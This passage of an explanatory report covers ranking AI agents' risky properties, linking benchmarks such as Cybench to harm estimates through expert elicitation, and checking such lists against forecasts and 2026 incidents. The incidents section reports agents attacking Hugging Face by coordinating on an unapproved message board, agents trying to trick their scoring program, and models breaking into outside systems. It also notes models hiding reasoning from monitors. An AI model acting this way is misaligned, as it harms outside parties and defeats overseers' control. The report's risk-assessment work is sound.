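Three of these five are also among the five most severe. This question did not restrict people to their own fields, so the overlap is some evidence that the high severity ratings for those three don't come only from worried specialists. However, no risk was chosen by as much as 30% of the panel, so the experts had no shared priority.

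Overreliance on AI was eighth on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside the experts' own fields may be more prominent in their minds, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale didn't capture. The definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the ten areas of harm covers either. Likelihood could be another reason, because people asked about their "concern" may worry more about a moderate harm that seems almost certain than about a terrible one that seems remote.

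### What an assessor could use

The assessor has two weeks to examine the overnight agent. The study supports looking at dangerous capabilities and misalignment early in that time, but it gives no guidance on which capability to test. The 21.5% figure doesn't apply to the agent, because it refers to harm from AI anywhere in the world over five years.

The comments may be more useful than the scores. One panellist expected "side effects, goal drift, and misinterpretation of human intent" to cause substantial harm even with mitigations. An assessor can test for each of these, for example by giving the agent an ambiguous purchasing instruction and checking whether it asks what the company meant.

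The answers also date from autumn 2025. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts surveyed after that might rate misalignment and dangerous capabilities differently. The paper describes its results as opinion at one moment in a fast-changing field.

A panel on properties would need narrower categories. Saeri and colleagues kept theirs broad to limit the work, but 28 of the 38 numbers for each risk concerned actors and industries. An expert with eight risks had to give 224 numbers for those questions, enough to rate 22 more items under both scenarios. A panel that asked only about severity could therefore have rated all eight dangerous capabilities separately.

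The organisers of such a panel should also ask about deaths and financial losses separately, so that an assessor can see which the experts expect. All the experts should rate a few properties in common, whatever their speciality. If specialists in self-modification score it at 30 extra losses per 1,000 companies and the rest of the panel scores it at 5, the organisers can publish both figures and ask each group for its reasons in the next round.

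Organisers can also apply a consensus rule to estimates of this kind, using the difference each expert sees between an agent with the property and one without it. For instance, they could require that at least 75% of the experts expect more harm from the agent with the property.

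## Using the list in evaluation and risk assessment

An assessor can use a panel's ratings to choose which properties to examine. To decide whether to release a system, the assessor also needs a way to measure each property, a level at which the company has to act, and an estimate of the harm at that level.

Suppose the company wants to rent out its agent, so a criminal group could become a customer. The panel has given a high rating to "can find security flaws in other companies' software". One way to measure this is with a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Cybench, for example, has 40 security puzzles and a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve each. The assessor could then take the property from rating to decision in five steps:

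| Step | What the assessor writes down |
|---|---|
| Definition | Given a program it hasn't seen before, the agent can find a security flaw and exploit it. |
| Indicator | The longest human solving time among the Cybench puzzles that the agent solves reliably |
| Test | Run each puzzle 20 times in a sealed environment, and count it as solved if the agent succeeds at least 19 times. |
| Threshold | If the agent reliably solves a puzzle that took the fastest team two hours, the company must add safeguards before renting it out. |
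| Effect on estimated risk | How much such an agent would raise a criminal group's chance of success, according to experts |

The two-hour limit is only an example. Justifying such a limit is the hardest part of the work because it depends on the estimate in the last row.

### Which properties have tests

Many properties have no ready-made test. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the EU's code. Their version of the list had 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than the final code. They looked up which benchmarks five large AI developers report using, selected five of those benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

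The researchers used a language model to label which properties each question tested. To check this method, they compared three models' labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, 31.2% tested unreliable performance and 17.2% tested discriminatory bias. These figures total more than 100% because one question can test several properties. Five of the 22 properties had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-modification, automated AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and coordinating badly or coming into conflict with them.

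For some of the agent's properties, the counts were:

| Property of the agent | Nearest entry in the EU list | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| States falsehoods as fact | Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Can find security flaws in other companies' software | Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Obstructs halting | Goal-pursuing, harmful resistance or power-seeking | 15 |
| Can write working changes to its own program | Self-replication, self-improvement or self-modification | 0 |
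| Has write access to its own program files | None, because the researchers did not map affordances | Not counted |

A high question count can overstate how well the benchmarks test a property. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the researchers acknowledge that a wrong answer there may show only that the model lacked the knowledge. They also count 88.2% of questions as relevant to the risk of harmful manipulation, because they treat hallucination and bias as parts of that risk. Only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

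A low question count can exaggerate a gap. The six benchmarks don't include Cybench, which tests offensive cyber skills directly, and the researchers left out coding benchmarks because they saw little direct relevance to safety. Developers also commission private tests. Prandi and colleagues reply that confidential results don't give the public any evidence of compliance. That is a fair criticism of the developers, but an assessor inside the company can use private tests. The number of questions also doesn't measure their quality, since a few puzzles that take hours to solve may reveal more about an agent than thousands of multiple-choice questions.

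An assessor who finds a zero in the table should therefore look for a specialised test or build one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts, who broadly agreed that benchmarks need to fit particular risk scenarios. Participants welcomed more open-ended tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's "cyber ranges", which are closer to real conditions.

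### Where to set the threshold

Jonas Schuett, who led the 2023 survey on safety practices, later led one on thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, most of them from a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. They rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The survey covered four types of threshold:

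- **Training compute:** the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses a figure of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk.
- **Capability:** what a model can do, together with the safeguards that would be adequate for it.
- **Red line:** a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- **Risk:** the probability and severity of harm.

The two-hour limit for the agent is a capability threshold. These results bear on how to set one:

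| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| A company should add safeguards if its system exceeds a capability threshold | 1.23 |
| The limits of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| It is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities | 1.13 |
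| Capability thresholds should draw on threat models, which describe how harm could occur | 1.05 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents also opposed letting governments alone set thresholds (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). The company in the example should therefore not choose the two-hour limit by itself, and it should let an outside tester repeat the Cybench runs.

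The experts did not settle what should happen after a system exceeds a threshold. They supported closer scrutiny before release (1.49) but were neutral on strict rules such as a ban on deployment (0.00), mainly because methods for estimating risk are unreliable. They were also unsure how many threshold tiers to set and how to justify each one.

Opinions differed most on training compute. Respondents agreed that it should not be the only test of whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20). Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using it to pick out systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these differences are rough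 estimates.

In a separate public consultation, 45 people answered open questions on the OECD's website. Twenty-six said that compute thresholds should complement other types of threshold, 14 suggested thresholds based on where a system is used or how many people it reaches, and 11 focused on autonomy. Their suggestions matter for a list of properties because a threshold based only on the model would miss a change in affordances. For instance, the Cybench result would stay the same if the company gave its agent access to a second bank account.

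Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the survey may have implied that they are. Some participants raised that doubt themselves.

Some laws set limits in terms of harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a Californian law, SB 53, that requires developers to assess risks of events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To work out which Cybench result is too high under such a limit, someone has to estimate how the result changes the chance of harm.

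### Why importance scores can't supply the estimate

Turning the panel's importance ratings into a risk score can give misleading results, because a rating of 4 isn't a probability. This applies, for example, when an assessor multiplies each property's rating by the agent's test result and adds up the products.

The earlier self-modification example shows the problem. The skill alone added no large losses per 1,000 companies, access to the files alone added one, and the two together added 30. If the panel rates each property 3, adding the ratings gives an agent 3 points for either property alone and 6 for both, so having both looks only twice as bad as having one.

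A sum also lets a good result hide a bad one. An agent that rarely states falsehoods could earn enough points to make up for blocking stop commands. According to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, critics of constructed rating scales also find them vague and say they lead to inconsistent judgements.

Weighted sums are quick to calculate and easy to explain, and they don't require experts to give probabilities they may not have. These are good reasons to use them for deciding what to test first, where a mistake wastes a few days. But a decision about release needs estimates of harm in units that mean something outside the questionnaire, such as losses per 1,000 companies.

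### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a method for getting such estimates from experts. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, explain how to use it. It is a modified form of Delphi with four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert looks into the question and answers it alone.
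2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's answers, compare evidence and sort out differences in how they read the question.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers average the second answers.

Unlike in a standard Delphi study, the experts can talk to one another directly.

When the question is about a quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for the limits first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

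Suppose the question is how many out of 100 criminal groups would complete an attack. One expert's best guess is 10%, with a range from 5% to 20% and 60% confidence. Another expert may give a range with 90% confidence, so the organisers have to convert both ranges to the same level before comparing them. They often choose 80% and use these formulas:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × (S / C)

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × (S / C)

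B is the best guess, L and U are the original limits, C is the expert's confidence and S is the standard level. For the first expert, S / C is 80 / 60, or 1.33:

new lower limit = 10 − (5 × 1.33) = 3.3%

new upper limit = 10 + (10 × 1.33) = 23.3%

The range gets wider because it now has to include the true value more often. If the original lower limit had been 2%, the formula would have given −0.7%, which the organisers would replace with 0. The formula is a simple approximation, and experts can correct the result in their second answer if it doesn't match what they believe.

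Hemming and colleagues cite research in which people were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence level, although asking everyone for an 80% range would be easier. Hemming and colleagues normally leave out the confidence question when asking for the probability of a single event, since people find it hard to say how sure they are of a probability. Asking about 100 groups instead of one avoids some of this difficulty.

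To combine the experts' answers, the organisers average the lower limits, the best guesses and the upper limits separately. If a second expert's converted range is 10% to 40% with a best guess of 20%, the group's best guess is 15% and its range is 6.7% to 31.7%.

The study of 76 participants in natural resource management tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, covering topics such as water temperatures and turtle strandings. The researchers randomly divided the participants into eight groups and later compared their estimates with the real figures. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and the second round improved the estimates further. This is good evidence that the protocol works for quantities that scientists regularly monitor, but weaker evidence that it works for criminals' use of AI, which nobody can monitor as closely.

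### Linking a puzzle to a probability

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study that used IDEA to link Cybench to one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group attacks a large company, and the step is developing and deploying malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of completing this step without AI at 25%.

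The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a language model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including five for discussion.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the most difficult puzzles. Today's models are much more capable than o1, so the lower range is out of date.

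These figures come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and nine attended, and two of those left halfway through. The researchers then excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, which left five people for the harder puzzles. They had worked in two separate groups, and their published second answers give these averages for four of the puzzles:

| Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
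|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy. Real attacks involve many connected problems, and few people know how to use a language model well for such work.

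The groups therefore disagreed about whether the benchmark measures the property. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not help. They suggest uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, and combinations of tests with different weaknesses. Both would cost more than running a benchmark, but they would address the question the experts disagreed about.

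The groups also moved further apart after discussion. For the 244-minute puzzle, their averages were 52% and 34% before discussion and 58% and 33% after. One member of group A went from 40% to 55%. The widening gap could be chance, since one group had three people and the other had two. Still, if the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen its members agree and might not have noticed that other experts could reach a very different answer.

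The difference affects where to set the threshold. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 35% chance for this step. Group A's estimates pass that limit somewhere between the 7-minute and 42-minute puzzles, so a two-hour threshold would be far too lenient. Group B's estimates are still within the limit for an agent that solves the 244-minute puzzle, so a two-hour threshold would be stricter than necessary.

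Some of the pilot's faults are easy to fix. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt that this pushed their estimates upwards, so organisers could vary the order. Solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since some puzzles take a long time only because they are tedious. One expert in group A gave this as a reason for a lower estimate on the 123-minute puzzle than on the 42-minute one.

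The experts also assumed that the criminals had full use of the model. An assessor has to estimate separately how many groups would get past the company's safeguards. If half of them would, and the estimate for those with access is 58%, the average chance is:

(0.5 × 58%) + (0.5 × 25%) = 41.5%

### From one step to a year's losses

The same research organisation, SaferAI, extended the pilot from one step to whole scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to choose the scenarios, break each into parameters, estimate the parameters without AI, select indicators, ask experts how AI would change the estimates, and combine the results. For an attack, the basic calculation is:

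expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per successful attack

Suppose 50 criminal groups could rent the agent, each would make four attempts a year, and a successful attack costs its victim $2 million. Without the agent, the chance of completing the malicious-software step is 25% and the chance of completing all the others is 20%, so an attempt succeeds 5% of the time:

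50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million

If the agent raises the 25% to 35%, an attempt succeeds 7% of the time and the expected loss is $28 million. If it also lets each group make twice as many attempts, the expected loss doubles to $56 million, but a test that measures only skill would miss the increase in attempts.

Each of these inputs is uncertain, so the researchers have a computer pick a random value for each one, favoring values that the experts consider likely, and calculate the loss. The computer repeats this many times. If the loss exceeds $100 million in 900 of 10,000 repetitions, the estimated chance of such a loss is 9%, which a regulator could compare with a risk threshold.

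The methodology also includes a check on whether experts read the estimates critically. The researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The check covered only one reviewer, but other organisers could easily repeat it.

A more serious difficulty is that the steps depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. If there is a 50% chance that an agent can do each of two steps, the chance that it can do both is 25% if the steps are independent, but 50% if the same skill determines both. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work because any pair of parameters may be connected.

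Risk models are also incomplete. In the cyber example, combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possible scenarios, and researchers can model only a few. Workshop participants warned that the results may therefore be lower limits on the total risk. The modelled scenarios can be enough to show that the risk is too high, but a low total for them doesn't show that the agent is safe.

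### Asking for the whole risk at once

Experts can instead estimate the final harm directly, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In that study, 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that chance.

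The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but the institute and a partner organisation found that a model had already done so by April 2025.

The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of a group of non-experts to complete a difficult piece of laboratory work, and at 0.4% if there were also protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening by suppliers of genetic material. The experts therefore expected these safeguards to remove nearly all of the added risk.

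This format suits a list of properties because it connects a test result to a harm in one question. It also lets experts consider routes to harm that the builders of a step-by-step model left out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that splitting a scenario into ever smaller steps will miss some of the ways events could unfold. But a single answer doesn't show which step on the way to the harm to block.

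Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may also come from capabilities the question didn't name, because an expert might expect an AI system that matches virologists to be advanced in other ways too. No one can check the estimates soon, either. A risk of 0.3% a year means about one such epidemic in 333 years, and 1.5% means about one in 67, so several years without an epidemic would fit both.

### Scarce experts and artificial ones

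Workshop participants thought that only people who understand both AI and the area of harm could give meaningful estimates of this kind. They described such people as even rarer than ordinary domain experts.

The workload makes the shortage worse. A scenario with twelve probabilities, each estimated for five levels of AI capability, requires 60 answers from every expert. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so one scenario would take at least three days, and few specialists could spare the time for ten.

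Good general forecasters could answer some of the questions. They are used to working with probabilities, and some workshop participants thought such forecasters could compete with specialists on certain tasks. It is still unclear whether they can judge how much a given AI skill would help with one technical step of an attack.

The methodology also uses language models as stand-in experts in a simulated Delphi process. Jackson and colleagues describe promising work in which the models' estimates correlated strongly with those of human experts or with known values. But correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Estimates of 20%, 40% and 60% would correlate perfectly with true values of 2%, 4% and 6%, even though each estimate is ten times the true value.

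Other research they review found that language models favoured well-documented subjects and that different models gave inconsistent answers. In the cyber domain, Quarks and colleagues found that the models' estimates were coherent and moved in plausible directions, but didn't establish whether they were accurate. Human experts also disagree, as in the Cybench pilot, so researchers don't have a reliable human answer to compare the estimates with.

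Another concern is circularity, because the estimators are the same kind of system as those being assessed. If developers of language models tend to overlook a danger, the models may have learned to overlook it too. More capable models might also recognise the purpose of the questions and answer strategically. Policymakers may be less willing to accept estimates from a model than from people, even if the model forecasts equally well.

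Jackson and colleagues don't rule out using language models as stand-in experts, since human experts are scarce, but they call for validation and human oversight. In practice, language models could produce first estimates for all 60 questions, while human experts answer a random sample of 15 before seeing those estimates, which may otherwise influence their answers. If the two sets of answers differ widely, the organisers shouldn't rely on the models' estimates for the other 45 questions.

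### Deciding with uncertain estimates

The accuracy an estimate needs depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards, while enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper limits. Two risk models can produce different estimates of a loss even when the same safeguard reduces it most in both.

The assessor can test whether a disagreement matters by repeating the calculation with each group's figures. In the example, the expected loss without the agent was $20 million a year. If the agent can solve the 244-minute puzzle, the expected loss rises to $46.4 million using group A's 58% and to $26.4 million using group B's 33%. The agent therefore adds $26.4 million a year by group A's estimate and $6.4 million by group B's.

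Suppose checking every customer's identity would prevent all of the added loss. If the checks cost $5 million a year, they are worth the money on either estimate, so the company can adopt them without settling the experts' disagreement. If they cost $15 million, they are worth it only if group A is right. The company then has a reason to pay for an uplift study and to wait for the results before renting out the agent.

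An uplift study can also check part of the risk model. If the risk model assumes that the agent raises novices' success at one task from 25% to 58%, but success rises only to 30% in a trial, the assessor should correct the estimate for that step. The other steps would still rest on expert judgement.

Workshop participants generally wanted updates when new evidence appeared, not only on a fixed schedule. They suggested recording each assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. For the rented agent, the record would include the language model's version, the number of criminal groups that could become customers and the share that the identity checks would stop. A new version of the model would require rerunning the Cybench tests, and a report that criminals had got past the checks would require a new estimate of how many have access.

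## How far such a list can be trusted

A published list is reliable if another panel of similar experts would produce much the same one. It is valid if the properties at the top make harm more likely or more severe. It is current if it still fits the systems in use. A list can have one of these qualities without another. For example, it would be reliable but not valid if two panels both put "states falsehoods as fact" first, while most of the damage came from agents that rarely state falsehoods.

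### Would another panel agree?

The most direct test of reliability is to split a panel at random and compare the halves' answers. Suppose each half has 60 experts, who rate the same 20 properties without seeing each other's answers, and the organisers compare the five properties each half rates highest. If the ratings were random, the two top fives would share 1.25 properties on average (5 × 5 / 20), and they would share four or more only about once in 200 trials. Four shared properties would be good evidence that the experts were not answering at random.

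Giving two panels the same list with the same wording tests only the respondents. To test the whole procedure, two teams of organisers would each have to draw up their own list of candidate properties.

No one appears to have done either for a list of AI properties. The nearest case is the Cybench pilot, whose two groups disagreed widely, but five people are too few to show how closely two panels of 60 would agree. Researchers could get part of the answer without a new survey by splitting an existing panel's data, such as the ratings of dangerous capabilities that 120 people gave for Saeri and colleagues. They would need the first-round ratings, because panellists saw the group's ratings after that round.

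There is more evidence on forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two conferences they had surveyed in 2022 with those from the four venues they added in 2023. For 35 of 38 milestones, the two groups' dates for a 50% chance of success were less than a year apart. Seniority made little difference to views on danger. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations.

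The results suggest that a second panel of the same kind would give similar averages, although these groups were not random halves of one panel. A different kind of panel might give different averages, since safety researchers and academics differed in Field's survey.

Organisers can also repeat a survey later. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 all produced a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2% for a 2019 survey. The mean was less stable, falling from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023 while the median stayed the same. When answers change, organisers also can't tell from the repeat alone whether the panel is unreliable or the world has changed and given experts good reasons to answer differently.

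### What the forecasting record shows

Nobody can directly measure how much a property matters, so the evidence on whether such a list is valid is indirect. Much of it comes from forecasts, which people can eventually compare with what happened.

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry. By Levermore's count, AI had achieved ten of them by February 2023, and the experts' forecasts implied about nine. Levermore also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and shuffling the experts' dates among the tasks gave 0.31. Levermore took the shuffled result as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would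 advance fastest.

A tougher comparison gives the experts less credit. Suppose someone had known only that about ten of the 32 tasks would happen, and had given each a 31% chance:

(10 × 0.69² + 22 × 0.31²) / 32 = 0.21

That person would have matched the experts without knowing anything about particular tasks. But Levermore's method put the experts at a disadvantage by rounding many of their probabilities down. The experts also showed some skill at ranking the tasks by likelihood. Of the eight tasks they gave at least an even chance, four (50%) happened, compared with six (25%) of the other 24. With so few tasks, that difference could be luck.

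A reader commenting on a forum copy of the post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is harsher about the 2022 survey, objecting that experts put several milestones about five years away although ChatGPT reached them within months.

The 2023 survey did badly on mathematics. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without more human input. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI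 denies having seen that work, but the dispute makes it arguable whether the agents solved the problem "without more human input". An earlier result may also fit the description. According to *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (The Washington Post, 2026), an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in May that Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946.

Both results came about 24 years before the forecast date. Forecasters who give 50% dates should expect some events to come early. The predicted order is harder to defend. Respondents expected this task to be the last of the 39 tasks, so their ranking was wrong as well as the date, unless machines can already do the other 38, which include wiring a new house unaided.

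The same respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2045 AI would routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. AI now proves theorems of that standard, almost 20 years early. It is less clear whether AI has met the whole milestone, because the two results above answer questions that mathematicians had already posed.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, the institute questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

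The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of questions, from May and June 2026. One question was whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The 2019 list covers failures in critical systems but leaves out deliberate attacks.

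Experts and superforecasters have disagreed more about extinction. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

Agreement between the two groups doesn't show that either is right. Most participants in the institute's biosecurity study expected AI to gain a particular ability only after 2030, but AI had already shown that ability by April 2025.

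LEAP also shows why it matters to decide in advance what counts as an answer. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Organisers of a property list could have the same difficulty if they wait until after an incident to decide which events would confirm an entry.

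Accuracy in forecasting dates is only weak evidence that an expert can judge which properties matter. A forecast is about when something will happen, while a rating of importance is about how much a property would change the harm a system does. An expert could be wrong by 20 years about when agents will start to obstruct attempts to halt them, and still be right that obstruction makes an accident much worse. Another might predict the technology's progress well but know little about how accidents happen.

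Wrong forecasts of when AI will gain an ability can still damage a list. Experts who think an ability is decades away are less likely to suggest it in an open round, and may give it a low score if the question doesn't tell them to assume that systems have it. The record of forecasts about mathematics is therefore a better reason to worry about what a list leaves out than about its ranking.

### Testing a list against the incidents of 2026

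Real incidents test a list more directly than forecasts do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored them.

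*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

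Suppose an assessor had used the 2019 list of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, including its exploratory part, before these tests:

| What happened | Nearest 2019 entry | Would it have led the assessor there? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate environments communicated | Access to input and output channels | Yes. The entry covers whether a system can change the number or nature of its channels. |
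| Agents tried to trick the scoring program | Access to itself or its reward system | Probably. The entry concerns rewards, and a test score is similar. |
| Hundreds of agents joined in | Social coupling | Partly. The entry concerns where one system ends and another begins, not whether separate agents will cooperate. |
| The attack lasted for days | Operator's ability to intervene | Partly. The entry covers whether an operator can halt a system, not whether anyone would notice the need. |
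| Models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real | None | No |

The closest example in the 2019 paper to the last row is the reverse case, in which a system learns from watching television that it lives in a simulation and then seeks access to the outside world. The list also has no entry for whether operators give the system correct information about its situation, which they failed to do in Anthropic's tests. A new candidate list could include both this and an item on misjudging reality, which might read "tends to act as if its actions have no real effects, despite evidence that they do".

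Hindsight makes matches easy to find, so four matches out of five may make the list, written seven years earlier, look more successful than it was. Many of the 2019 entries are broad, and someone who already knows what went wrong can connect almost any incident to one of them. The attack surprised even one of its investigators, who works on such risks and titled a post about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

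A fairer test would use people who don't know the outcome. They would read a description of the evaluation as it stood beforehand and choose the five entries they would check first. If they often chose access to channels, the list would deserve some credit. Everyone in the field has now heard of these incidents, so organisers would have to collect such choices routinely, before each evaluation begins.

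The comparison also needs tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 1,000 evaluations gave agents a way to change their channels and five led to a break-in. An assessor who predicted a break-in each time would have been right in 0.5% of cases. The entry could still be useful if break-ins were even rarer in evaluations without that access, but we can't tell that from the incidents alone.

A match between an incident and a listed property also doesn't show that the property caused the harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Until someone has answered such questions, the incidents are better evidence that the 2019 list has gaps than that it is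 valid.

### How lists go out of date

Researchers revised one expert agenda, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), after only a year. It sets out priorities for AI safety research, not properties of systems. A committee of eight drafted it, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries could comment in writing and at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a revised version in July. All eight original committee members were among the 14 on the new steering committee, so turnover is unlikely to explain the changes.

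The revision kept most of the structure, and both versions cover how to assess risks, develop trustworthy systems and control them after deployment. "Societal resilience", which means preparing society for failures and misuse, went from a subsection to a fourth main area because such incidents had become more common. The revision also put more emphasis on models that anyone can download and on systems that undermine oversight, for example by detecting when someone is testing them.

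A new companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Interruptibility and legibility have counterparts among the ten main entries in the 2019 list, but other principles, such as being able to trace an action to a particular agent and keeping groups of agents stable, have none.

These comparisons suggest that a list goes out of date mainly because it is missing topics. But part of this pattern may come from writing agendas by agreement. Adding a topic is easier than deleting one that a colleague works on, so old entries may stay longer than they would if a panel had to rate them.

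An entry can also stay relevant while an assessor's evidence for it becomes weaker. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that this check is becoming less dependable, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

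Suppose a panel in 2025 gave a high score to "writes out its reasoning in readable form". An agent may still have that property in December 2026, but the property now reassures the assessor less, because the agent may do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The organisers should keep the property, since the institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. They should also add an item such as "can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning", and ask the panel to rate the two together.

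### When to ask again

How soon to repeat an elicitation depends on how quickly entries go out of date and how many outdated entries an assessor can accept. If a share *r* of the entries goes out of date each year, the share still current after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. An assessor who accepts up to 20% outdated entries should have a new list when this share falls to 0.8:

t = ln 0.8 / ln(1 − r)

| Entries going out of date each year | Time until 20% are out of date |
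|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years |
| 20% | 1 year |
| 40% | 5 months |

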